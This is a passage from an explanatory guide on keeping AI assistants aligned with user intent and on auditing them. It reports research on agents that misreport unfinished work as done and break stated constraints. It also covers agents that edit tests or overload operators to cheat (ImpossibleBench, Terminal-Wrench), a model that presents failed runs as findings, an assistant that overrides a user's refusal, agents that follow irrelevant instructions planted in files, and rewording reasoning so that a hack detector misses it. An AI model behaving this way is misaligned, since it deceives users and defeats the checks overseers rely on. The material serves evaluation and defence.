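An assistant might avoid these difficulties by not inferring a goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that it should instead increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affect what happens later. Empowerment is measured as the mutual information between the user's current action and future states, which is roughly how much knowing the action helps predict the future. For example, if a user is equally likely to choose either of two doors, the choice carries one bit of information about where they will end up if the doors lead to different rooms, and none if they lead to the same room. An assistant can increase the user's empowerment by moving an obstacle out of the way, without knowing where the user is going.

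A theorem connects this to reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√empowerment ≤ (β / e) × user's average reward

where β describes how reliably the user picks better actions. Raising empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward the user can expect. The proof assumes that the user can eventually reach every state and that all patterns of reward over those states are equally likely. Real wishes are far less evenly spread, since hardly anyone wants to miss a dinner they promised to attend.

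In the cooking game Overcooked, the empowering assistant had the highest score in all three kitchens. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that inferred the player's reward. The players were all simulated. The reward-inferring assistant also had to rely on the player's behaviour and couldn't ask questions, so the result doesn't show that an empowering assistant would beat one that can ask.

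Empowerment is also a proxy, and it can conflict with what the user wants. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and so give up many possible holidays. An assistant whose goal was to keep their options open would oppose the decision. It would also never cancel the celebrity newsletter that the inbox owner no longer wants, whereas an assistant that learns goals can be told to cancel it. Keeping options open is more useful as a rule for cases where the assistant still has to guess. If it is unsure whether to archive or delete a message, for example, it should archive it, because the user can undo that but not a deletion.

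## Asking, inferring and following changes of mind during a task

Once a task is under way, an assistant relies mostly on the user's request, a proxy that can go out of date within minutes.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents for failures by the agent, counting only those where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The sessions came from developers who had published their chat histories with their code or opted in to a tool that publishes session logs. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted 29,896 possible failures, with supporting quotations for each. Many were false alarms, because the model sometimes flagged behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer, or attributed to the agent the state of files that weren't in the log. In a second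 pass, the same model discarded every case that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The most common failure, in 38.33% of episodes, was breaking a constraint the developer had stated. One developer wanted a minimal change that would let a database column be empty, but the agent built a full migration workflow. In 26.95% of episodes the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 22.58% it misreported its own work, typically by claiming unfinished work was done. An episode could involve more than one type of failure.

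Underspecified requests caused 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes. For example, an agent took "pagination" to mean a page that scrolls forever, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. Asking the developer would have prevented that. Asking would help much less with broken constraints, because in 73.68% of those episodes the agent had clearly received the instruction and didn't follow it. The figures for causes are less certain than those for the forms of failure, since GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' 72% of the time for causes and 84% for forms.

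GPT-5.4 labeled about 90% of episodes as wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust but damaging nothing, although its severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Only 1,504 episodes ended in a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those needed the developer to correct the agent. That percentage is high partly because the researchers didn't count mistakes that agents fixed before the developer objected. The method also misses failures that developers fixed silently or never noticed, so the shares better reflect what developers complain about than everything that goes wrong.

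### Three ways to miss a request

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) classifies an agent's mistakes by which part of the action is wrong. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends him $30, it has chosen the wrong tool. If the user wants to send $30 and the agent sends $300, it has used the right tool with a wrong parameter. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, the agent has assumed one interpretation without grounds, because the user might have wanted to decline.

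Their program, ProvenanceGuard, checks for these mistakes in order before an action runs. It first uses a language model to check whether the tool suits the agent's current step. It then tries to trace each name, date or amount to the user's request or to an earlier result, skipping text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Finally, a model that hasn't been shown the proposed action looks for different actions that the request would support equally well. If it finds any, the program blocks the action so that the user can say what they meant. The checks apply only to tools that change something, so the agent can still search and read freely.

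She and colleagues ran ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on recorded agent runs. In 148 runs that contained a mistaken action, mostly because the request was incomplete, it missed the mistake 2.1% of the time. A model that only judged whether the action was misaligned missed it 44.3% of the time. Putting all three checks into a single prompt lowered this to 14.7%, which means that much of the improvement came from asking better questions. On office tasks, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% of mistakes, compared with 32.4% for the simple judge, and interrupted 13.0% of successful runs instead of 31.2%.

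### When to ask and when to infer

ProvenanceGuard stops the agent whenever a second reading is plausible, however little is at stake. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, instead weighs the burden of an interruption against the harm of a wrong guess. His example is LookOut, an assistant that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if it was high. The value-of-asking calculation for the inbox weighs the same two things, but Horvitz adds that the thresholds should change with the user's situation.

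In the inbox example, a question took half a minute of the user's time, and the assistant did best to ask when the chance of a commitment was between 0.85% and 50%. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that an interruption takes 0.9 minutes of their time, the range shrinks to between 1.5% and 10%. If it takes a full minute, asking about a single message is never worthwhile, because clearing the message saves only a minute. The assistant should then leave the message where it is and ask in the evening.

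Horvitz found that people reading a longer message wanted more time before accepting help with it, so LookOut waited longer before offering. If the user ignored its question, it showed an apology and disappeared. Users could also set the two thresholds. Another of Horvitz's twelve principles is to do less when uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user finish.

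Waiting to ask does more harm in a long task, because the agent keeps building on its guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 tasks involving online tools, office work and code repair, removed something important from each request, and supplied it at a chosen point in the agent's work. The figures below show the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on the online-tool tasks. A missing goal means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't specify which data to use.

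| When the agent learned what was missing | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the task, while clarifying an input stays useful until about halfway. The first conclusion fits the table fairly well, since only about a quarter of the benefit remains 30% of the way through. The second seems overstated, because from that point on the gain over never knowing is at most 0.03, and some of these averages come from few tasks. Clarifying a missing rule, by contrast, could still help late in the task. In code repair, an agent that learned of a rule at 90% succeeded more often than one that never learned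 of it (0.68 against 0.56). An agent should therefore ask what the user wants before it starts and which data to use soon afterwards, and a user who remembers a rule late should still mention it.

The researchers also gave three models a tool for asking questions and let them decide when to use it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, but on average its first question came 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but a developer can test a current model the same way, or require it to check the goal before the first action that changes anything.

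### What to ask

A question helps only if the answer is informative and the assistant uses it properly. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The user had up to six goals but had told a robot only some of them. The user was also wrong about the starting position, so their plan wouldn't work. Each language model saw the stated goals, the user's plan, the real starting position and the one the user believed in. It then had to name all the user's goals, and naming an extra one counted as an error.

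None of the models asked a question on its own, although the prompt called for an immediate answer. The researchers then told the models to ask, and another model with access to the true goals answered as the user. Gemma-4-26B's share of perfect answers rose from 13% to 42% on block-stacking puzzles but changed little on the other four kinds of puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B's share rose from 19% to 27% on block stacking but fell on all the others, in one case from 52% to 37%.

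One reason is that both models became more likely to add goals the user didn't have. Gemma's rate rose from 17% of answers before asking to 33% afterwards, and Qwen's from 11% to 36%. The simulated user was also unreliable, sometimes making false statements and sometimes listing every goal, which left the questioner nothing to work out. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much real users' answers would help, but it does show that an assistant can end up further from the user's goal after asking a question and getting an answer.

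Some of the models' questions were directly about what the user wanted. Others were about something in the user's plan that the stated goals didn't explain, such as why a robot should calibrate its camera if nobody had asked for a picture. An inbox assistant could likewise ask, "You told me to archive mailing lists, but you starred two messages from the school's list. Should I keep those?" The user can answer in one word, and the answer changes what the assistant does. There is no evidence yet that this second kind of question works better in general. Qwen asked mostly this kind and gained less than Gemma.

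*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a simulated customer who has limited patience. The customer's request has a fault, such as a missing requirement, a false assumption, a wrong value or a confusing phrase. Each question uses some of the customer's patience, a rejected proposal uses more, and when too little remains the agent must act on what it knows. The researchers compared several agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro on this benchmark, called Drift-Bench++.

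| Agent | Shopping tasks completed | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Has a plain instruction to ask | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Also keeps a ledger of what the customer wants | 56.3% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| Keeps a ledger and verifies | 56.9% | 71.6% | 57.5% |
| Learns from earlier tasks how to ask | 58.0% | 71.4% | 59.5% |

Most of the gain in the two service settings came from asking at all. The airline results varied by several points between runs, so the differences there among the agents that asked mean little. In shopping, where asking helped least, one published method for planning questions completed only 45.6% of tasks, fewer than the agent that never asked. Only 36% of the plain asker's questions concerned a requirement it still needed to discover. With the ledger, 46% did, presumably because the agent could see what it already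 knew.

The customers are simulated, but the faults also occur in practice. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform and found misaligned intent in 23.7%, under a strict rule that required two judges to agree. Those sessions used more tool calls and received lower scores on average.

### Do questions annoy users?

Asking questions before making a recommendation can make people more satisfied with an assistant, though a developer might worry that questions irritate people and lower the product's ratings. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people each used an assistant for three imaginary decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions were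 more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a 7-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood them better. Only 17% of them agreed that answering had taken extra effort.

The result covers two relevant questions with two choices each. It doesn't show how people would react to the tenth question of the day or to being interrupted during other work, so Horvitz's concern about timing still applies.

People in the experiment who had answered questions were also more likely to accept faulty recommendations. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated plainly in the instructions. Those who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and spent 55 seconds on average reading a recommendation, compared with 81. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a topic the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant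 might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, respect the answer, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week too late. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault of this kind, and 43% of those with a fault in a topic the assistant hadn't raised.

Some of the saved time was a real benefit, because people who had answered questions accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% against 61%). Their recommendations also suited their preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of a more suitable answer. Higher satisfaction doesn't show that the answers contain fewer mistakes. A developer who trains on such ratings could end up with an assistant that asks questions mainly because people like being asked. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the software run extra checks on the topics it has asked about and show the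 user which requirements it has checked.

### Recording the goal

By the end of a long conversation, the user's goal is scattered over many messages, some of which no longer apply. The simplest design gives the model the whole conversation and relies on it to work out which parts still count. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. It turned 125 tasks, including coding, mathematics and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements but ended with the same goal as in the original task. Eight models got between 58% and 64% of the tasks fully right when given that goal in a single message, and between 18% and 26% in the conversations with the most revisions.

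The average score was 0.778 when the user stated the final goal in a single message and 0.469 when the user reached it through revisions. Most of this drop came from the revisions, a failure called intent drift, rather than from the number of turns. To separate the two effects, the researchers stated the final goal in the first message and then had the user send as many further messages as in the conversations with revisions, all confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was then 0.734.

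Condensing the conversation didn't reliably help. On one set of conversations, the plain design scored 0.367, a running summary scored 0.354 and another compaction method scored 0.392. A summary can keep both an old value and its replacement, and the model still has to choose between them. Compaction can also drop an instruction, as it did in most of the inbox sessions described at the start.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues' alternative, StateForge, uses a second model to keep a separate list of the user's current requirements. This model rewrites the list after every user message, and StateForge places it just before the latest message in the agent's input. The average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. The second model can be small, since one with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion.

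The improvement may not have come from the list's structure. When the researchers gave the agent an ordinary recap, with the same number of model calls and amount of text, the result was statistically indistinguishable from StateForge's. The evidence therefore supports restating the current goal, in whatever form, before the agent acts. The best reason to use a written list is that the user can read and correct it.

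Even a perfectly accurate list raised the score only to 0.549 when the old conversation was kept alongside it. Starting the final step with only the list might do better, but it would discard useful results along with the outdated messages and leave any mistake in the list uncorrected.

### Updating the record

When a user withdraws a requirement, the assistant must also drop anything it inferred from that requirement. Suppose the inbox owner says that mail from a certain client is urgent, and the assistant infers that it should keep that client's invoices at the top. If the owner later says that the project is over and the assistant deletes only the note that the client's mail is urgent, it will still keep the invoices at the top. StateForge therefore marks each entry as either stated by the user or inferred by the assistant, and removes an inference when its basis disappears.

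An assistant can also put a new value in the wrong place. Zhang, Cao and colleagues saw this often in tasks where the model filled in the fields of a software command. An inbox assistant would make the same mistake if its owner moved Thursday's dinner to Friday and it changed the reminder's date instead of the dinner's. Each update should therefore specify the entry it replaces.

In Drift-Bench++, the customer can change their mind without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them think again. After such a change in the retail setting, the agent that never asked succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the one with a ledger and verification. The difference was smaller in shopping, at 46% versus 53%. A ledger can't include a change that the user hasn't mentioned, so the agent has to check with the user again before it does something important.

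Restating the goal at that point may help. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also tested an agent on tasks such as deliveries in a simulated environment. Revisions lowered its partial-credit score by 0.103, but the loss disappeared when the user restated the complete goal at the end. The share of tasks the agent got fully right didn't change. The assistant could write the restatement and ask the user to correct it. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment often accepted faulty answers after a short look, so the assistant should show only the entries that have changed or matter for the next action.

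### Staying within the task

An agent also reads files, web pages and messages written by other people, and some of these contain instructions. It needs some of those instructions to do its job and should ignore the rest. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell the difference, using a benchmark of 89 computing tasks. The researchers removed a necessary detail from each request and put it in a file or a program's output that the agent would probably read, next to a harmless but irrelevant instruction. In one task, the user wanted to recover records from a damaged database. The useful note identified the corrupted file, and the irrelevant instruction was to save the version number of the operating system's kernel.

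The score multiplies two rates. The first is how often the agent finishes the task after seeing the useful detail, counting only tasks it can do when the request is complete. The second is how often it ignores the irrelevant instruction after seeing it.

| Model | Used the detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
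| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at the original tasks, but it usually did the extra job as well. A test that only checked whether the agent finished its task would not have revealed this. Models found it harder to ignore irrelevant instructions that resembled the task. One model ignored 88% of the generic instructions but only 50% of those written to fit its task.

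Filtering instructions out of everything an agent reads can keep it within its task. With GPT-5.4 mini, one such filter reduced the rate of irrelevant actions from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed useful details. Another defence has the model check whether each instruction serves the user's task. On the same model, it reduced irrelevant actions to 7% and kept completion at 33%, but it worked less well on the other two models that Mavali and colleagues tried, so a developer would have to test it on the model they plan to use.

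The goal record could also list what the assistant may do without asking, so that the software can block everything else, though none of these experiments tested this. An email from the school might say that the trip has moved to 14 June and ask parents to reply with a shoe size. The assistant should use the new date to decide that the message matters, but it should not send the reply, because its owner never gave it permission to write to anyone. A list of permissions also helps when the instructions come from the user. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents sometimes treated a developer's question about the code as permission to change it.

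### A goal record for the inbox

The inbox assistant starts with the goal statement its owner approved and adds two conclusions of its own. Partway through the morning's mail, the owner writes that newsletters can go, even the ones with dates. "Go" could mean archive or delete, but the assistant doesn't need to ask which, because the record already forbids deletion. The record doesn't settle whether the school's trip notices, which arrive through a mailing list, count as newsletters. One answer will cover every future notice, so the assistant asks, and the owner says to keep them.

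| Entry | Before the revision | After the revision | Basis for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep anything I have promised, that someone is waiting for, or that has a date on it | The same, except for newsletters | Owner's message, 9:20 |
| 2 | Archive the rest. If unsure, leave the message and list it for the evening | No change | Goal statement |
| 3 | Never delete, unsubscribe or reply without asking | No change | Goal statement |
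| 4 | Keep newsletters that mention a date (concluded from entry 1) | Removed | Entry 1 no longer supports it |
| 5 | Keep the school's trip notices (concluded from entry 1) | Keep the school's trip notices (stated by the owner) | Owner's answer, 9:21 |
| 6 | Work done: kept nine dated newsletters under entry 4 | Archive those nine | Removal of entry 4 |

The assistant shows the owner entries 1 and 5 and says that nine newsletters are about to move to the archive. It stores the old version in a log. The owner can restore it from there, but the assistant won't read it while sorting the rest of the mail.

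## Checking results against the goal

After the inbox assistant archives those nine newsletters, someone should check whether the inbox is now the way its owner wanted it. The assistant's own report isn't enough, because agents often claim to have finished work they haven't. The owner can check one morning's mail in a few minutes, but the developer has to check thousands of inboxes and repeat the check after every update. The developer can't rely on complaints to find mistakes, because users don't complain about messages they never saw.

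### What a passing test leaves out

Programmers have relied on automatic checks for decades, so software offers the best evidence of what such checks miss. Suppose the inbox assistant doesn't recognise 29 February as a date and archives messages that mention it. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this and supplies a unit test that uses 29 February 2028. The agent could correct the rule for leap years, add an exception for 2028, or edit the test so that it always passes. The test passes in all three cases, but the exception will fail in 2032, and editing the test leaves the bug in place.

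Part of the user's goal is already missing before anyone writes a test. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, describe a prompt as a lossy projection of what the user has in mind. Little of what the user considered and rejected, or why, reaches the prompt. If the user writes "make it fast", the agent may produce code that is fast but very hard to maintain. A test loses more, because its writer reduces the prompt to a few examples with known answers:

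intent → prompt → test

Even a perfect test of whether the result satisfies the prompt would miss whatever the user left out of it. The result therefore has to be checked with the user, or against a goal statement the user has approved.

### Would people accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic tests with human decisions about the same code. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and are run on the change an AI proposes (a pull request, or PR). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects whether they would accept 296 such changes from five models. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

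Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automatic pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 points to 24. Even after the adjustment, reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

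The adjustment assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. It may also be too small, since reviewers could have accepted some of the human changes because they recognised them from years earlier. In that case the true difference is less than 24 points, though probably still large.

Reviewers rejected some changes because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others for poor quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. How much quality matters depends on the user's goal. Someone who will run a script once may not care about its style, but the maintainers of a project may have to work with the code for years.

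METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The automatic scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but METR regards this as weak evidence of a widening gap. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, well within the margin of error. The tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks.

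Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one change and not every correct solution. METR's reviewers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem. A developer should still read some of the failures as well as some of the passes.

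### Tests that contradict the request

When an agent passes a test, it is hard to tell whether it solved the problem or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by taking tasks from existing coding benchmarks and making the tests contradict the written request. For example, the request might ask for the largest number in a list while the test expects the smallest. An agent can pass only by violating the request, so the researchers call its pass rate on these tasks its cheating rate.

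Some agents modified the tests. Others used operator overloading, changing what a symbol such as "==" does so that a comparison can succeed whatever the code returns. Zhong and colleagues also found that the cheating rate depended on the prompt, the agent's access to the tests and the feedback it got after each attempt. A developer should therefore measure this rate with the prompts and permissions the product will use.

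An agent's cheating rate on impossible tasks differs from the share of its ordinary passes that are cheats, because it has less reason to cheat when it can solve the task. Suppose an agent honestly solves 70% of ordinary tasks and cheats to pass 30% of the rest. It passes 79% of all the tasks, and about one pass in nine is a cheat.

It is arguably reasonable for an agent to trust the test over the request, since people often describe what they want carelessly. The developer can settle this in the prompt by telling the agent which to follow and asking it to report any conflict, as most users would want. The developer can then count how often the agent reports one.

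Belenky and colleagues worked with Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks in which researchers told agents to cheat. It contains 3,632 runs in which an agent earned the automatic reward through an exploit. Of these, 2,243 are classed as "hollow implementation", in which the agent satisfies the check without building what the task called for. The runs show that an automatic check can reward a great deal of work that nobody would want, but not how often agents cheat unprompted, since these agents were following instructions.

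### Grading real work by hand

The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). People graded the output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

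Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% score does not mean that 65% of the work was usable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the report contained findings would have passed it.

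Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Leading the index therefore didn't mean that Epoch could hand its work over to the model.

Epoch's grades reflect one organisation's work and standards, and another employer might reach a different conclusion. A developer who wants to know which of two models sorts mail better should have people grade both on that task.

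The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it as at least equally good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was first released, so progress has been fast. The standard is demanding, since some clients would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

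### Auditing an assistant in use

Developers can check a deployed assistant in much the same way. They need an audit sample, a random set of cases that people judge directly against the user's goal and that nobody uses for training. For the inbox assistant, the procedure might be:

1. Draw mornings at random from all the mail the assistant has sorted, not only from those that users rated or complained about. Auditors need users' permission to read their mail, so the team should check whether the users who agree differ from those who refuse.
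2. Judge each morning against the goal statement. Auditors see the original mail and the resulting inbox, but not the assistant's explanation, the proxy score or the version of the assistant.
3. Draw a new sample after every update, and compare the auditors' verdicts with the proxy.
4. Keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a while.
5. Follow both groups for several months.

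Suppose the team's proxy is the share of mornings followed by a week in which the user retrieves nothing from the archive. An update shortens the evening digest of archived mail, and the proxy rises from 70% to 90%. The auditors judge 400 mornings from before the update and 400 from after it. They find the assistant did what the user wanted on 272 mornings (68%) before the update and 240 (60%) after it.

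The fall is 8 points, but two random samples will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed. The usual calculation is

standard error = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 400) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 3.4 ≈ 1.4 to 14.6 points

So the assistant has probably got worse, but perhaps only slightly. With 100 mornings in each sample, the interval would have run from a fall of 21 points to a gain of 5, and the team could easily have dismissed the result as chance.

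Comparing each verdict with the proxy helps to explain what happened.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mornings with no retrievals | 280 | 360 |
| Of these, successful | 252 (90%) | 234 (65%) |
| Mornings with a retrieval | 120 | 40 |
| Of these, successful | 20 (17%) | 6 (15%) |
| All successful mornings | 272 (68%) | 240 (60%) |

A morning without retrievals was a good sign before the update, but afterwards a third of such mornings were failures. The shorter digest made users less likely to notice that the assistant had archived something they needed, so they didn't look for it. The correlation between the proxy and the verdicts fell from 0.72 to 0.31. Because it was still positive, a team that checked only whether the two were related would have kept using the proxy.

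The team can get a more precise answer by running both versions on the same 400 mornings of stored mail. If the new version does worse on 50 of them and better on 18, the fall is again 8 points, but the interval narrows to 4 to 12 points. This only tests the sorting, because stored mail can't show how users would react to the shorter digest.

A random sample can easily miss rare disasters. If the assistant deletes something important on one morning in a thousand, a random sample of 400 mornings has a 67% chance of containing no such case. The team should therefore also search for deletions, replies to strangers and other actions that are hard to undo. The team must leave those cases out of the success rate, because it didn't choose them at random.

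### Keeping a comparison group

The auditors compared mornings before the update with mornings after it, but the mail itself may have changed in between. A new school term, for instance, might bring more notices with dates and make sorting harder for any version. The auditors can check this against the users who stayed on the old version. If that group's success rate was 68% during the same weeks, the update is the likely cause of the fall, but if it was 61%, the mail is the more likely cause.

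The team has to choose this group at random. If users chose for themselves, the cautious ones might keep the old version, and they probably check the archive more often. The team should also give everyone urgent security fixes, even though this makes the comparison less clean.

Some problems take months to develop. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) argues that an assistant's replies can come to depend less on the user's latest message and more on the assistant's earlier guesses about the user. The user may not notice, because the assistant seems increasingly familiar and useful. In Yao's example, an exhausted user tells an assistant at midnight that they don't want to write a report for their manager. The assistant knows that the user fears losing their job, so it treats each refusal as a need for an easier way to write the report. The user gives in, finishes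 within half an hour, feels proud and trusts the assistant more.

In a survey the next morning, the user would report being satisfied. The assistant may have been right, since the user did need to keep the job. But it overrode a clear refusal, and the user's growing trust makes this more likely to happen again. Yao offers a theory and an illustration but no data, so we can't tell from this how common the pattern is. A developer can look for it by comparing new users with long-standing ones, and by checking how often the assistant keeps pressing after a user has said no.

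For the inbox, the team could ask both groups after three months how many commitments they had missed, whether they still read their own mail and whether the goal statement was still right. It should also contact people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users leave because the assistant lost something important, and 90% of the other 700 are satisfied. A survey of current users would show 90% satisfaction, although only 63% of the original 1,000 are satisfied users.

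### Predicting engagement before release

Experiments with real users are slow, so developers look for ways to predict their results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses with a conversational assistant. Each of Meta's experiments takes seven days to show how a change affects engagement, and Meta can test only a few of the changes its teams propose.

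Meta trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. To compare a proposed version of the assistant with the current one, Meta has both answer the same 4,832 prompts and averages the classifier's scores for each. A formula then combines the difference in scores with three other facts known in advance to predict how engagement will change over seven days. Returning within six hours is a proxy for engagement over a week, which is itself a proxy for what users get out of the assistant.

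Li and colleagues finalised the formula and then tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The system makes no prediction when its evidence is unclear. It predicted a rise or fall in 75 comparisons and was right in 58. In the other 17 the experiment found no clear change, so the system never got the direction wrong. Using the classifier's score alone gave 72 predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction. On F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed changes, the full system scored 81.1% and the classifier alone 34.3%.

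Nearly all of this improvement came from one of the added facts, whether the proposed model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one. In 35 comparisons between tiers, the classifier's score pointed the wrong way 31 times. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the full system scored 66.7% and the classifier 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta uses the system to choose between stages of a model's training and between sets of standing instructions, and most of those comparisons are within a tier.

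Improving the system's accuracy would only make it better at predicting engagement, which Li and colleagues state is not the same as user welfare. A user may come back within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because the problem is still unsolved. They also warn that optimising for engagement could reward needlessly long conversations, and that the system could screen out a version that helps a small group of users without much affecting the total. They use the system only to decide which versions to test first, not to measure welfare or decide which versions to launch.

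The warning has a mathematical basis. Suppose a prediction has a correlation of 0.8 with engagement, and engagement has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit to users. The correlation between the prediction and the benefit must then lie within

0.8 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.40 ± 0.52

so it could be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. Two positive links don't guarantee a positive relation overall. The developer has to compare the prediction with audited results directly.

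### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors' random mistakes tend to make a change look smaller than it is. Suppose auditors correctly judge 90% of the good mornings and 90% of the bad ones. A true fall from 72.5% to 62.5% would then look like a fall from 68% to 60%, so the 8-point fall the inbox team measured would be a true fall of 10 points. The team can estimate the error rate by mixing in cases whose users have already said what they wanted, much as METR mixed in human code that the projects had accepted.

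Auditors' mistakes are more dangerous when the assistant causes them. Wen and colleagues found that training on human judgements can teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. Suppose the new version explains its decisions so persuasively that auditors pass 30% of the bad mornings instead of 10%. They would then report a success rate of 67.5%, and a true fall of 10 points would look like a fall of half a point. Auditors therefore shouldn't see the assistant's explanations until they have recorded a verdict.

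Model judges are much cheaper than people, but they may share the assistant's faults. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts learns to produce answers that fit that judge's blind spots and biases. If developers then retrain the judge alongside the assistant, the two can end up with the same blind spots instead of losing them. A judge from a different developer might help, but models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

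A model judge may also depend on what the agent writes about its own work. On the Terminal-Wrench runs, model judges caught 62% of the hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning, with the instruction to cheat removed, and 44% when they could see only its actions. In both cases, the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. An agent that wrote innocent-sounding reasoning could therefore escape detection more often. Belenky and colleagues tested this on their own small detector. They had another model reword the reasoning in 30 hacks that the detector had caught, leaving every command unchanged, and the detector then missed 7 of them.

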